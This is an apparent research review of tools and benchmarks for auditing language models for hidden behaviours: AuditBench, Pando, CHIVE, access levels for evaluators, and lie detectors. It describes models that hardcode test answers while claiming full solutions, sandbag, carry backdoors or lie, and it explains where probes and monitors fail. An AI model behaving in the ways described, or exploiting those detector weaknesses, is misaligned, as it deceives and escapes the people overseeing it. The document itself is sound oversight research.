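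Other tools distracted the agent from things it would have found by itself. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to misconduct they did not engage in, and the agent spent its time following up these false confessions. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated black-box tester, had a similar effect. Agents that received them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and succeeded in only 30.9% of runs.

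The agent also had trouble turning clues into a hypothesis. For example, one model hardcodes the answers to test cases when a programming problem is impossible, and presents the result as a full solution. The SAE correctly showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. The clue is obvious to someone who already knows the secret, which is a reason to distrust demonstrations in which a researcher matches readings to a known answer.

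Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might close some of this gap. But it would also make better use of chat, so the uplift might not grow.

AuditBench can't show how often the tools would lead an auditor to flag a model that has no hidden behavior, because all 56 of its models have one and the agent gets ten guesses. The sandbagging game suggests that such false positives could be a serious problem.

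### Pando: the same ten answers for everyone

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando so that auditors need little investigative skill. Its 720 models each follow a planted yes-or-no rule, for example about a car's price and colour. Every auditor saw the same ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. One language model wrote down the rule it inferred, and another used that rule to predict the audited model's answers to 90 further inputs. The score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would get about half.

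A white-box tool may seem valuable only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. To address it, they varied whether the models explained their rules truthfully, falsely or not at all. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions in each group.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
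|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

If a model explains itself truthfully, asking it questions works better than any method of reading its internal signals. If it doesn't, gradients and relevance patching (a refinement of gradient attribution) help by about 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens and SAE features make almost no difference. Auditors seldom know in advance which kind of model they have, so there is a case for using gradients as well as asking.

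Gradients helped much more with identifying the fields than with predicting answers. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 for models without explanations. But an auditor who knows that the rule depends on price still has to work out the price at which the answer changes, and ten examples may not reveal it.

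To see why the methods differed, Zhong and colleagues recorded the importance that each method assigned to five fields in 80 of the car-buying models. With relevance patching, whether the rule used a field explained about 56% of the variation in these scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and 2% for the logit lens. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored. The model has to represent a car's colour to process the description, so colour shows up in its activations even when the rule doesn't use it. Gradients are less prone to this problem because they measure how sensitive the answer is to a field.

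The paper also proves a limit on uplift. Let $D$ be the answers the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the internal reading and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. For the best possible predictor,

$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

where Acc is the predictor's accuracy and $I$ is the information the reading adds about the answer once the auditor knows everything else. A reading that repeats the transcript therefore can't help, however accurate it is. The lower limit of zero holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless reading. Real auditors don't always manage this, as AuditBench's honesty steering showed.

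Even in Pando, where internal signals helped, a simple program that used only the models' answers did almost as well. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and took a vote among them, scoring 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on models with false ones. Relevance patching beat it by 2.6 points in one case and 0.2 in the other. The program had the unfair advantage of knowing that the rules were decision trees, but much of what the gradients contributed was still available from a good enough analysis of the answers.

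The uplift is also larger when the auditor has fewer answers. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points, and its lead shrank as the number of examples grew. Gradients would therefore be most useful when each test takes a lot of time or compute, as with a long agentic task. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these methods and gained only 1 to 2 points of accuracy over relevance patching.

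### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

AuditBench and Pando both use behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary models and tests what causes it. Its four steps are sample, screen, investigate and verify.

The pipeline first samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. For one prompt, Qwen3-8B had to write a short story about two shows from a list of 14. All 30 responses included *Phineas and Ferb*.

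A language model then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour. When it flags something, it writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether the story uses that show. The question stays fixed so that the investigator can't later redefine the behaviour to suit its results.

Next, an investigator agent runs counterfactual tests by editing the prompt. The model had written that it chose *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was popular, but the show was also first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it 4 times in 30, down from 30 in 30. Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the pipeline discards investigations with low scores.

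The researchers use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the explanations, which are often incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from hypotheses the investigator thought worth testing. The pipeline produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma-3-27B and 4,433 claims from 4,714 prompts. The researchers kept 1,294 of the claims after removing those with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once or results that did not replicate. An investigation costs about $2, so an auditor could run hundreds of them on a new model.

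### The transcript-only baseline

In the transcript-only baseline of the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other copies of Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. They could not steer Gemma or edit the prompt, because that would have meant running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The table gives each predictor's AUROC.

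| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

All nine combinations with a tool scored below the transcript alone, some slightly and some considerably. Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. Changing the number of calls or tokens per call produced no gain for Opus, nor did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings. The result was the same on Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning on or off, and on the full, unfiltered set of claims.

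This negative result is strong partly because the researchers who reported it had good reason to want the tools to succeed. Karvonen led the development of activation oracles, and the other three helped create NLAs.

### Why the readings didn't help

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, a user had pasted code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained the odd expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the expression by itself. The NLA's descriptions mentioned preventing optimisation throughout and never mentioned recovered code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

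In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma used "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default did eliminate the behaviour. The description was plausible and perhaps accurate, but it gave the wrong cause.

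Because NLA descriptions rarely state a cause, the predictor has to infer one from hints. A judge found at least one supporting hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The hints contained some information, but nearly all of it was already in the transcript. Adding the hints to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by 0.001.

When the NLA changed a predictor's answer, it moved the answer towards "this edit has no effect" more than four times in five. With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered, rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, and fell by about 2 points overall. Missing a real effect is the more serious error for an auditor. If the same tendency appears in safety work, an auditor would too often conclude that a feature of a test wasn't causing a model's good conduct.

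People who use these tools often say the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools are needed for this, using four case studies from the NLA paper. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of malformed training data. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. The cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every case and both models. So a capable model could have suggested these explanations without seeing any activations. Four cases aren't many, and the test doesn't cover another use of the tools, scanning large numbers of transcripts for something nobody thought to ask about.

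The researchers also trained models on the outcomes of the experiments. Two Qwen models then predicted the effects of edits on their own behaviour about as well as Opus did from the transcript. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. The models therefore seem to have learned general facts about how Qwen behaves, and there was no sign that Qwen used its own internal state to make its predictions.

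### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses all three kinds of tool in its system cards, and Karvonen and colleagues defend the practice. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. The cards also tend to present cases where a tool's output was unusually specific, so those outputs may be more informative than average.

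They also argue that evidence of what a model believed can be useful even if nobody knows what the belief caused. System cards often make claims about such beliefs, for instance that a model viewed a way around its permissions as legitimate. If an NLA's text mentions concealment when nobody asked about it, the auditor has something to investigate.

However, many of these claims about beliefs are interesting only because of a causal claim behind them. For example, learning that a model considered its workaround legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it thought otherwise. CHIVE tested the tools on this kind of causal claim. Researchers also often take the reading after the model has acted, so they may find a representation of having deceived someone, which is not the same as an earlier intention to deceive.

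The researchers conclude that causal claims based on readings "should only be treated as suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like theirs. Ideally, an auditor would check each claim by changing the prompt or the activations. That seems right, and it applies to Anthropic's score for evaluation awareness.

Most case studies in system cards have no transcript-only baseline, so readers can't tell how much the tools for reading internal signals contributed. Adding one would take little work. A person or model could study the transcript and write down what seems to be going on before anyone looks at the internal readings.

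### Easy secrets and hard ones

It's fair to object that nobody needs a tool to answer CHIVE's questions, because anyone who can sample from the model can simply run the edit. The researchers accept this but say it is unavoidable, since a test needs known answers and internal readings matter most where there is no other way to check. They regard CHIVE as a proxy, so failing it is a bad sign but doesn't prove that a tool would fail elsewhere.

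The test also favours the transcript in a less obvious way. An investigator that reads text and edits prompts discovered every behaviour and proposed every cause, so a cause that shows up only in the activations had little chance of entering the dataset. CHIVE is therefore convincing about questions that a reader could pose from the transcript, but much less informative about hidden motives. Unstated evaluation awareness falls in between, because an auditor can easily suspect it but has no clean way to remove it and see what happens.

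Planted behaviours can be easier to detect because narrow training leaves traces. Researchers trained one model to keep a word secret, and an auditor could find the word by looking for concepts that were active at the start of the model's turn but appeared nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as the order of a list, so nothing looks out of place. This probably explains much of the difference between CHIVE's result and the successes in earlier auditing games. It would also fit AuditBench's finding that white-box tools helped only with one kind of document-trained model, since training on documents can leave traces that are especially easy to read.

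But planting a behaviour doesn't always make the auditor's job easier. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied the side effects of training behaviours into test models. They retrained 80 of Pando's models to follow the same rules by a gentler method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The original models scored about 14% lower than the base model on conversation, and the retrained ones recovered much of that loss. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. A separate set of 19 test models showed a similar correlation.

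Some of Pando's poor results for the logit lens may therefore come from damaged models rather than from the method. The correlation means that the ranking of tools in any of these benchmarks depends partly on the targets' training. It doesn't show that the lens would beat the ten answers alone on an undamaged model, and Wang and colleagues found no comparably clear link for most of the other tools.

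A better test would use a behaviour that arose naturally and that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried this with a method that needs more than chat but reads no activations. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable numbers. They then compare the result with full training:

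$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training everything}}$$

A model that already has the tendency should need less of a push, so its $R$ should be high even when $p$ is small.

Qwen3.6-35B sometimes produces false claims that it has run code. The researchers' test prompts didn't trigger this behaviour, and only a large automated search had found prompts that did. With 5% of the numbers trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had never found. These comparisons are imperfect because safety training probably works against both of those behaviours, which may slow the learning.

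The results on Gemma-3-27B avoid this problem. Gemma tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and training 5% of the numbers was enough to bring this out almost fully. Training it to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with references to birds, neither of which safety training obviously discourages, took at least 25%. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and it can only test for a behaviour the auditor already suspects.

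## How much access does an audit need, and can data or computing power replace it?

A developer that won't share a model's activations can instead offer an auditor more queries, more time or documents about the model's training. Whether these are a fair substitute depends on what the auditor wants to find out. In the most direct experiment so far, internal signals barely improved one kind of audit, but another kind had no realistic chance of succeeding without them.

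### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on queries and limited documentation. Their main complaint is that a black-box test can show that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can show that a failure doesn't exist unless the auditor also makes assumptions about the model.

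Deeper access allows tests that go beyond queries. With token probabilities, an auditor looking for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can see whether a rewording makes the forbidden reply slightly more likely, even while the model still refuses. Gradients speed up this search by indicating which changes to the prompt are worth trying. With white-box access, the auditor can also change the activations directly, without finding a prompt. Every prompt acts through the activations, so a model whose safeguards withstand these changes may also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of, although the direct evidence Casper and colleagues cite for this comes from image models.

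Fine-tuning reveals abilities that a model has but normally doesn't show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training on a few harmful examples can undo most of this. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore estimate what someone who stole it could make it do. White-box access also lets the auditor study the model separately from the filters around it. Someone who sees only that a request failed can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. Documents and training data let the auditor trace a problem to its source.

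Casper and colleagues' example of testing whether a model panders to users' politics is less convincing. They argue that if a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample replies. But a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" has to represent those words, so the classifier would nearly always succeed, whether or not the model panders.

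Casper and colleagues establish which techniques each kind of access permits, but not how much those techniques improve an audit. AuditBench and CHIVE have since shown that an auditor can have a technique and gain nothing from it. Casper and colleagues allow for this when they call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit, though whether such access is necessary seems to depend on the audit.

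### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about the model, and time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, which is enough to run existing tests but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. The paper combines the three parts into access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

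| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies, raw reasoning, training checkpoints, a version without safety training, filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token log-probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
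| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for models with much greater capabilities. They reserve AL3 mainly for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a deployment decision that depends on the results.

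AL1 gives evaluators more access than "black-box" suggests, since it includes the model's raw reasoning. The "grey-box" label for AL2 overstates how useful that level is for reading internal signals. The paper classes some activations as grey-box, but its list for AL2 contains none, so an evaluator at that level could fine-tune the model but not run a probe on it.

Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) may be very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. But they accept some trades, such as using log-probabilities to partly make up for a short evaluation. Suppose a model picks option B on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who samples 100 answers will know that rate to within about 9 percentage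 points, while one who can read the probability of "B" needs only one query. A single query is enough only when the model answers straight after the question, because a model that reasons first may reason differently each time.

### What a level curve shows

Goyal and colleagues measured the trade-offs between access, data and compute. Their auditor is a small neural network that receives some information about a model and predicts whatever the audit is meant to find out. They varied its access $\ell$, from outputs alone to every hidden layer; its data $n$, the number of queries or transcripts; and its compute $p$, defined as the number of adjustable parameters in the auditor's network. For each combination, they trained auditors of different designs, tested them on new cases and recorded the best score, $P(\ell, n, p)$.

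A level curve joins all the combinations that reach the same score $c$, as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height:

$$\{(\ell, n, p) : P(\ell, n, p) = c\}$$

For example, an auditor might reach an AUROC of 0.90 with 200 transcripts and activations, or with 2,000 transcripts and no activations. Both combinations lie on the 0.90 curve, so at that score the auditor can replace the activations with ten times as many transcripts. The ratio can differ at other scores. Reaching 0.95 might take 300 transcripts with activations and 30,000 without, or no number of transcripts might be enough without them. Where a curve runs parallel to the data axis, extra data doesn't improve the score, so it can't replace any access.

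$P$ is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might get more out of the same resources.

### Fairness gaps and substituted answers

The first audit estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for person $x$, and $A$ is the person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the auditor 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. A bigger auditor network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

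This makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs. If an auditor compares the acceptance rates of 50 people from each group, and both rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10. With two people from each group, it is 0.50. An auditor who has asked about too few people gains little from also seeing the activations for those people.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The substitute is similar to the original, but the classifier places it in the opposite class with about the same confidence. An auditor that saw only the prediction performed at chance (AUROC of about 0.50), however much data or compute it had, because a single "yes" or "no" doesn't show which input produced it.

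How well this audit works depends mainly on access. Averaged over all the amounts of data and compute, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains input details that later layers discard, so the auditor can notice when those details don't match the query. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

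The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant where the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction, auditors could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone, because such inputs are unusually close to the boundary between the two predictions. A more sophisticated cheat would also forge the activations. Goyal and colleagues argue, plausibly, that consistent activations across several layers are harder to fake than a single answer, but they tested only activations that the model had actually computed for the substitute input.

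### One hidden layer against 3,000 transcripts

The third task uses four open language models and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor sees the question and the reply but not the system prompt. At the lowest level of access, it has the text of the reply. Higher levels add a summary of the token log-probabilities and then the activations, starting with a layer very close to the output.

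That one layer added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. A network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts.

Two of the combinations let us estimate how many more transcripts an auditor would need to make up for losing access to a hidden layer. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.92. With text and log-probabilities but no hidden layer, it scored 0.90 even with 3,000 transcripts, so thirty times as much data didn't replace the layer. The last increase, from 1,800 to 3,000 transcripts, raised the score by 0.013. If improvement continued at that pace, the auditor would need roughly 6,600 transcripts to catch up, or 66 times as many. The true multiple could be higher because the gains were shrinking.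 It could also be lower because the 3,000 transcripts already covered every statement in the training set, and new statements might improve the auditor more than further replies to the old ones.

The average hides large differences between the models. The last column of the table gives values interpolated between the amounts of data that Goyal and colleagues tested.

| Model | No hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | Transcripts that replace the layer |
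|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | About 900 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | About 2,800 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | More than 3,000 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | More than 3,000 |

Data was a good substitute for access on Mistral, at a rate of about nine to one, and just about good enough on Gemma. The average favours access mainly because of Qwen. Without Qwen, data scores slightly higher, at 0.910 compared with 0.905 for the hidden layer. Because the results differ so much between models, an audit standard should not set a single rate, whether 66 to one or any other.

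The comparison is also unfair to the auditor without activations. Goyal and colleagues hid the system prompt from the auditor but left it in place when they ran the transcripts through the models to collect activations. The activations could therefore reveal that the model had been told to deceive, which an auditor with only the text had to guess. Some of the apparent benefit of activations may come from this indirect access to the instructions, which a developer could supply without sharing any activations.

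The text auditor also can't read sentences, because it receives word counts compressed into 128 numbers, without word order. A person who knows that Bishkek is a city would recognise "Bishkek is actually a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine" as a lie without any training transcripts. The exchange rate holds for this kind of auditor, but a knowledgeable reader would need far less access to do the same task well.

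### New kinds of lie

An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie, so Goyal and colleagues took the networks trained on instructed lies and tested them, without retraining, on other kinds of lies from the same collection. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on the others.

The new lies came from three situations. In one, a user announces a harmful plan and asks a dangerous multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in a neutral setting. In another, the user asks only whether the model knows the answer, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In the last, the model misdescribes its own character. The table gives AUROCs after training on 3,000 transcripts. Dashes mark where the collection has no usable data.

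| New kind of lie | Access | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a wrong answer | Text | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.53 | – |
| | Text and log-probabilities | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.76 | – |
| | All layers | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Denies knowledge | Text | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.63 | – |
| | All layers | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Misdescribes itself | Text | 0.73 | – | – | 0.65 |
| | All layers | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

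For wrong answers, adding the hidden layers made the auditor worse than it was with log-probabilities, and the drop was clear on Llama and Mistral. With full access, more training data also lowered the average score on new lies, from about 0.70 with 100–300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000, although the score rose in some of the eleven combinations of model and test. Goyal and colleagues suspect overfitting. Activations contain many details specific to the training lies, including traces of the instruction to deceive, and an auditor with more examples learns those details better. The eight numbers that summarise the log-probabilities contain fewer such details.

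Other work finds the same weakness in probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes that scored above 0.95 on data like their training data but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lie scored about 0.28 on several other kinds of falsehood, which means it mostly rated true statements as more likely to be lies than false ones. Such a probe would be useful with its sign reversed, but an auditor without labelled examples of the new lies wouldn't know to reverse it.

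Instructed lies may be especially poor training for an auditor. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from honest replies almost perfectly. But it flagged only 9% of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without instruction, and only 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The uninstructed lies were subtler, which explains some of the difference.

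The activations may still contain the information despite this failure. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into their main directions of variation. A language model then read the texts at the two extremes of each direction and picked the directions that seemed to reflect deception in general. In a test about insider trading, probes limited to these directions closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the new lies. In a test about sandbagging, they closed 25%. The 0.67 therefore partly reflects how this auditor uses its access, and a better method could make the same access more useful.

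### Identical words, different truth

Internal signals seem most useful for detecting false denials of knowledge, because an honest "I do not know the answer" and a dishonest one can be the same sentence. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied these lies in the same collection. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on them for Llama, far below chance. Checking whether the reply denied knowledge scored 0.916, since 125 of the 139 lies were denials and most of the honest replies weren't. A high score on the full set may therefore show only that a detector has learned to recognise a denial.

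They then compared only replies with exactly the same words, 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On Llama and Qwen, their three main directions for deception, built from role-play, did no better than random directions could. They got better results from a direction built by contrasting questions a model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not at all on the fourth.

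Here the activations do contain something that the reply lacks. But an auditor who can send more queries can also get it by asking the same question without the threat and seeing whether the model answers correctly. The benchmark used much the same method to establish what the models knew. Goyal and colleagues didn't let their auditor choose its own queries, and they list this ability among the resources they didn't vary. Well-chosen queries could be much more useful than thousands of ready-made transcripts.

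### Better auditors with less access

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest held that summer, gives some idea of what stronger auditors can do. Teams built lie detectors for several open models, and the contest ranked black-box and white-box methods separately. Black-box detectors could question the suspect model and use a smaller language model as a judge. The research group EleutherAI had its judge first answer each question without seeing the suspect's reply, then list the factual claims in the reply and decide whether it was deceptive.

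This method reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the public rankings, and EleutherAI's white-box version reached 0.945. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day scored about 0.95 without internal access and 0.97 with it. Internal access therefore added around 0.02 for both teams, far less than the 0.13 that a hidden layer added for Goyal and colleagues' auditor. Most of EleutherAI's extra signal probably came from token probabilities. EleutherAI showed the suspect model its own transcript, asked whether the reply was honest and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It used an activation probe only in a minority of cases. All five linear probes that it tested ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

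Most of the lies in the contest were factual claims that a judge could check, which favours black-box methods. But a judge weaker than the suspect model may not know the answer, and some deception in long tasks consists of leaving things out.

Raw reasoning, which evaluators would already get at AL1, can be more useful than activations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 models to hide something they believed, and confirmed each belief by finding it in the model's written reasoning. Three detectors that used activations or log-probabilities had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies (0.5 is chance), but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A judge that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that their method favours this judge, since they kept only beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. The judge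 would do much worse on a model that had learned not to write its beliefs down.

### How far the exchange rates carry

The classifiers in the fairness and substitution tasks take five numbers as input and have three hidden layers, the largest with 32 units. The auditor in those tasks also trained on more than a thousand similar models whose true fairness gaps or substituted answers were known, a resource that doesn't appear on any axis. Nobody auditing a frontier model has a thousand similar models to practice on, including some whose developers are known to have cheated. The lie detector likewise needed a label for every transcript, and auditors don't have such labels for the lies a model tells in real use.

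The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the numbers. If the outputs define the property, as with a fairness gap, more queries are the obvious request. If the outputs carry no trace of the property, as with a well-chosen substitute answer, no number of them will help. A rare backdoor is close to the second case, which largely reconciles Goyal and colleagues' claim that resources can replace one another with Charnock and colleagues' doubts. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and compute together for each objective, which seems better than one access requirement for every audit.

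Computing power is the least tested of the three. The largest auditor network in the lie-detection task had 30,000 parameters per layer of access, and making such a network bigger is a very limited use of computing power. An auditor could instead use a more capable judge or run many investigators at once. In Anthropic's experiments, language models fine-tuned to detect lies had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and prompting a larger model often worked better. Pooling the findings of many investigator agents also helped in Anthropic's auditing game, but those agents already had access to the model's internals and training data, so the result doesn't show that computing power can replace either. Testing that would require running the same game with far more agents and no internal access.

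## What technical systems would carry internal signals into an evaluation?

An auditor who has permission to use a model's activations still needs software to get them out of the running model. A model server runs the model and records or alters its activations. An evaluation harness sends the test prompts and requests the activations for each one. The auditor also needs storage for the results, a permission layer that controls who may request what, and a record of every setting so that someone else can repeat the run.

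Researchers have built most of the necessary systems for open models, and these are now fast enough for a serious audit, even of a model with a trillion parameters. With closed models, the harder problem is trust, because an outsider can't see whether the server carried out a request correctly.

### Why ordinary serving software gets in the way

vLLM and SGLang, two leading open-source model servers, use shortcuts to produce as much text as possible from each GPU. Several of these shortcuts destroy activations before anyone can copy them, or make them hard to find.

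One shortcut is for the server to process many people's requests together. At each step it stacks the activations of all the tokens it is processing in one table, with one row per token. Suppose an auditor's prompt has five tokens and two customers are each waiting for their next word. The table has seven rows, and the auditor's might be rows 3 to 7. At the next step the auditor's request needs only one row, another customer's prompt may have arrived, and row 3 may belong to someone else. A script that kept reading row 3 would then save another customer's activations as the auditor's.

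The server also splits long prompts into chunks. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source tool for running probes on live models. At each step, the tool uses the server's schedule to work out which request each row belongs to. If the server has processed $c$ tokens of a request, then row $i$ of that request's current chunk, counting from 0, is the token at position $c + i$. For example, with a 3,000-token prompt in chunks of up to 2,000 tokens, row 10 of the second chunk is the token at position 2,010.

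Large models don't fit on one GPU, so the server splits each layer's weights across several, and the GPUs add their partial results together. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the problem this creates for recording signals from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters that the company ran on eight GPUs. Recording on every GPU before the addition would produce eight incomplete lists. Goodfire recorded after the addition, when recording on every GPU would produce eight copies of the same list.

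Servers also fuse several operations into one GPU program so that intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention, the usual method for computing attention, discards each block of attention scores as soon as it has used it. An auditor who wants to know which earlier tokens a token attended to therefore has no stored scores to copy.

Fusing can also cause a mistake that is hard to notice. In models of the Llama family, vLLM merges the last addition in each layer into the next layer's work. Each layer therefore passes on two lists, the feed-forward output $f_\ell$ and the running total without it. The activation $h_\ell$ is their sum. Khatri warns that a simple recording script takes only $f_\ell$. Because $f_\ell$ has the same length as $h_\ell$, a probe trained on $h_\ell$ would still run on it and return a meaningless score.

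Khatri checks for this by running the same small models on vLLM and on Hugging Face Transformers, a slower standard library, and requiring the activations to agree to within 0.1%. Such checks are worthwhile because they can expose errors. In *Introducing*, a post announcing the tool interp-engine, Lin (2026) reports that comparing it with other tools on more than 50 models uncovered multiple incorrect outputs in the others.

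Finally, servers save time by recording the whole sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it. A replay needs fixed sizes, so a step with 31 tokens may run in a graph recorded for 32, with one token of padding (*CoRun*, 2026). Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a piece of Python code that runs when the model reaches a chosen layer. Hooks don't run during a replay, so they record nothing. Turning CUDA graphs off solves this but makes the model much slower.

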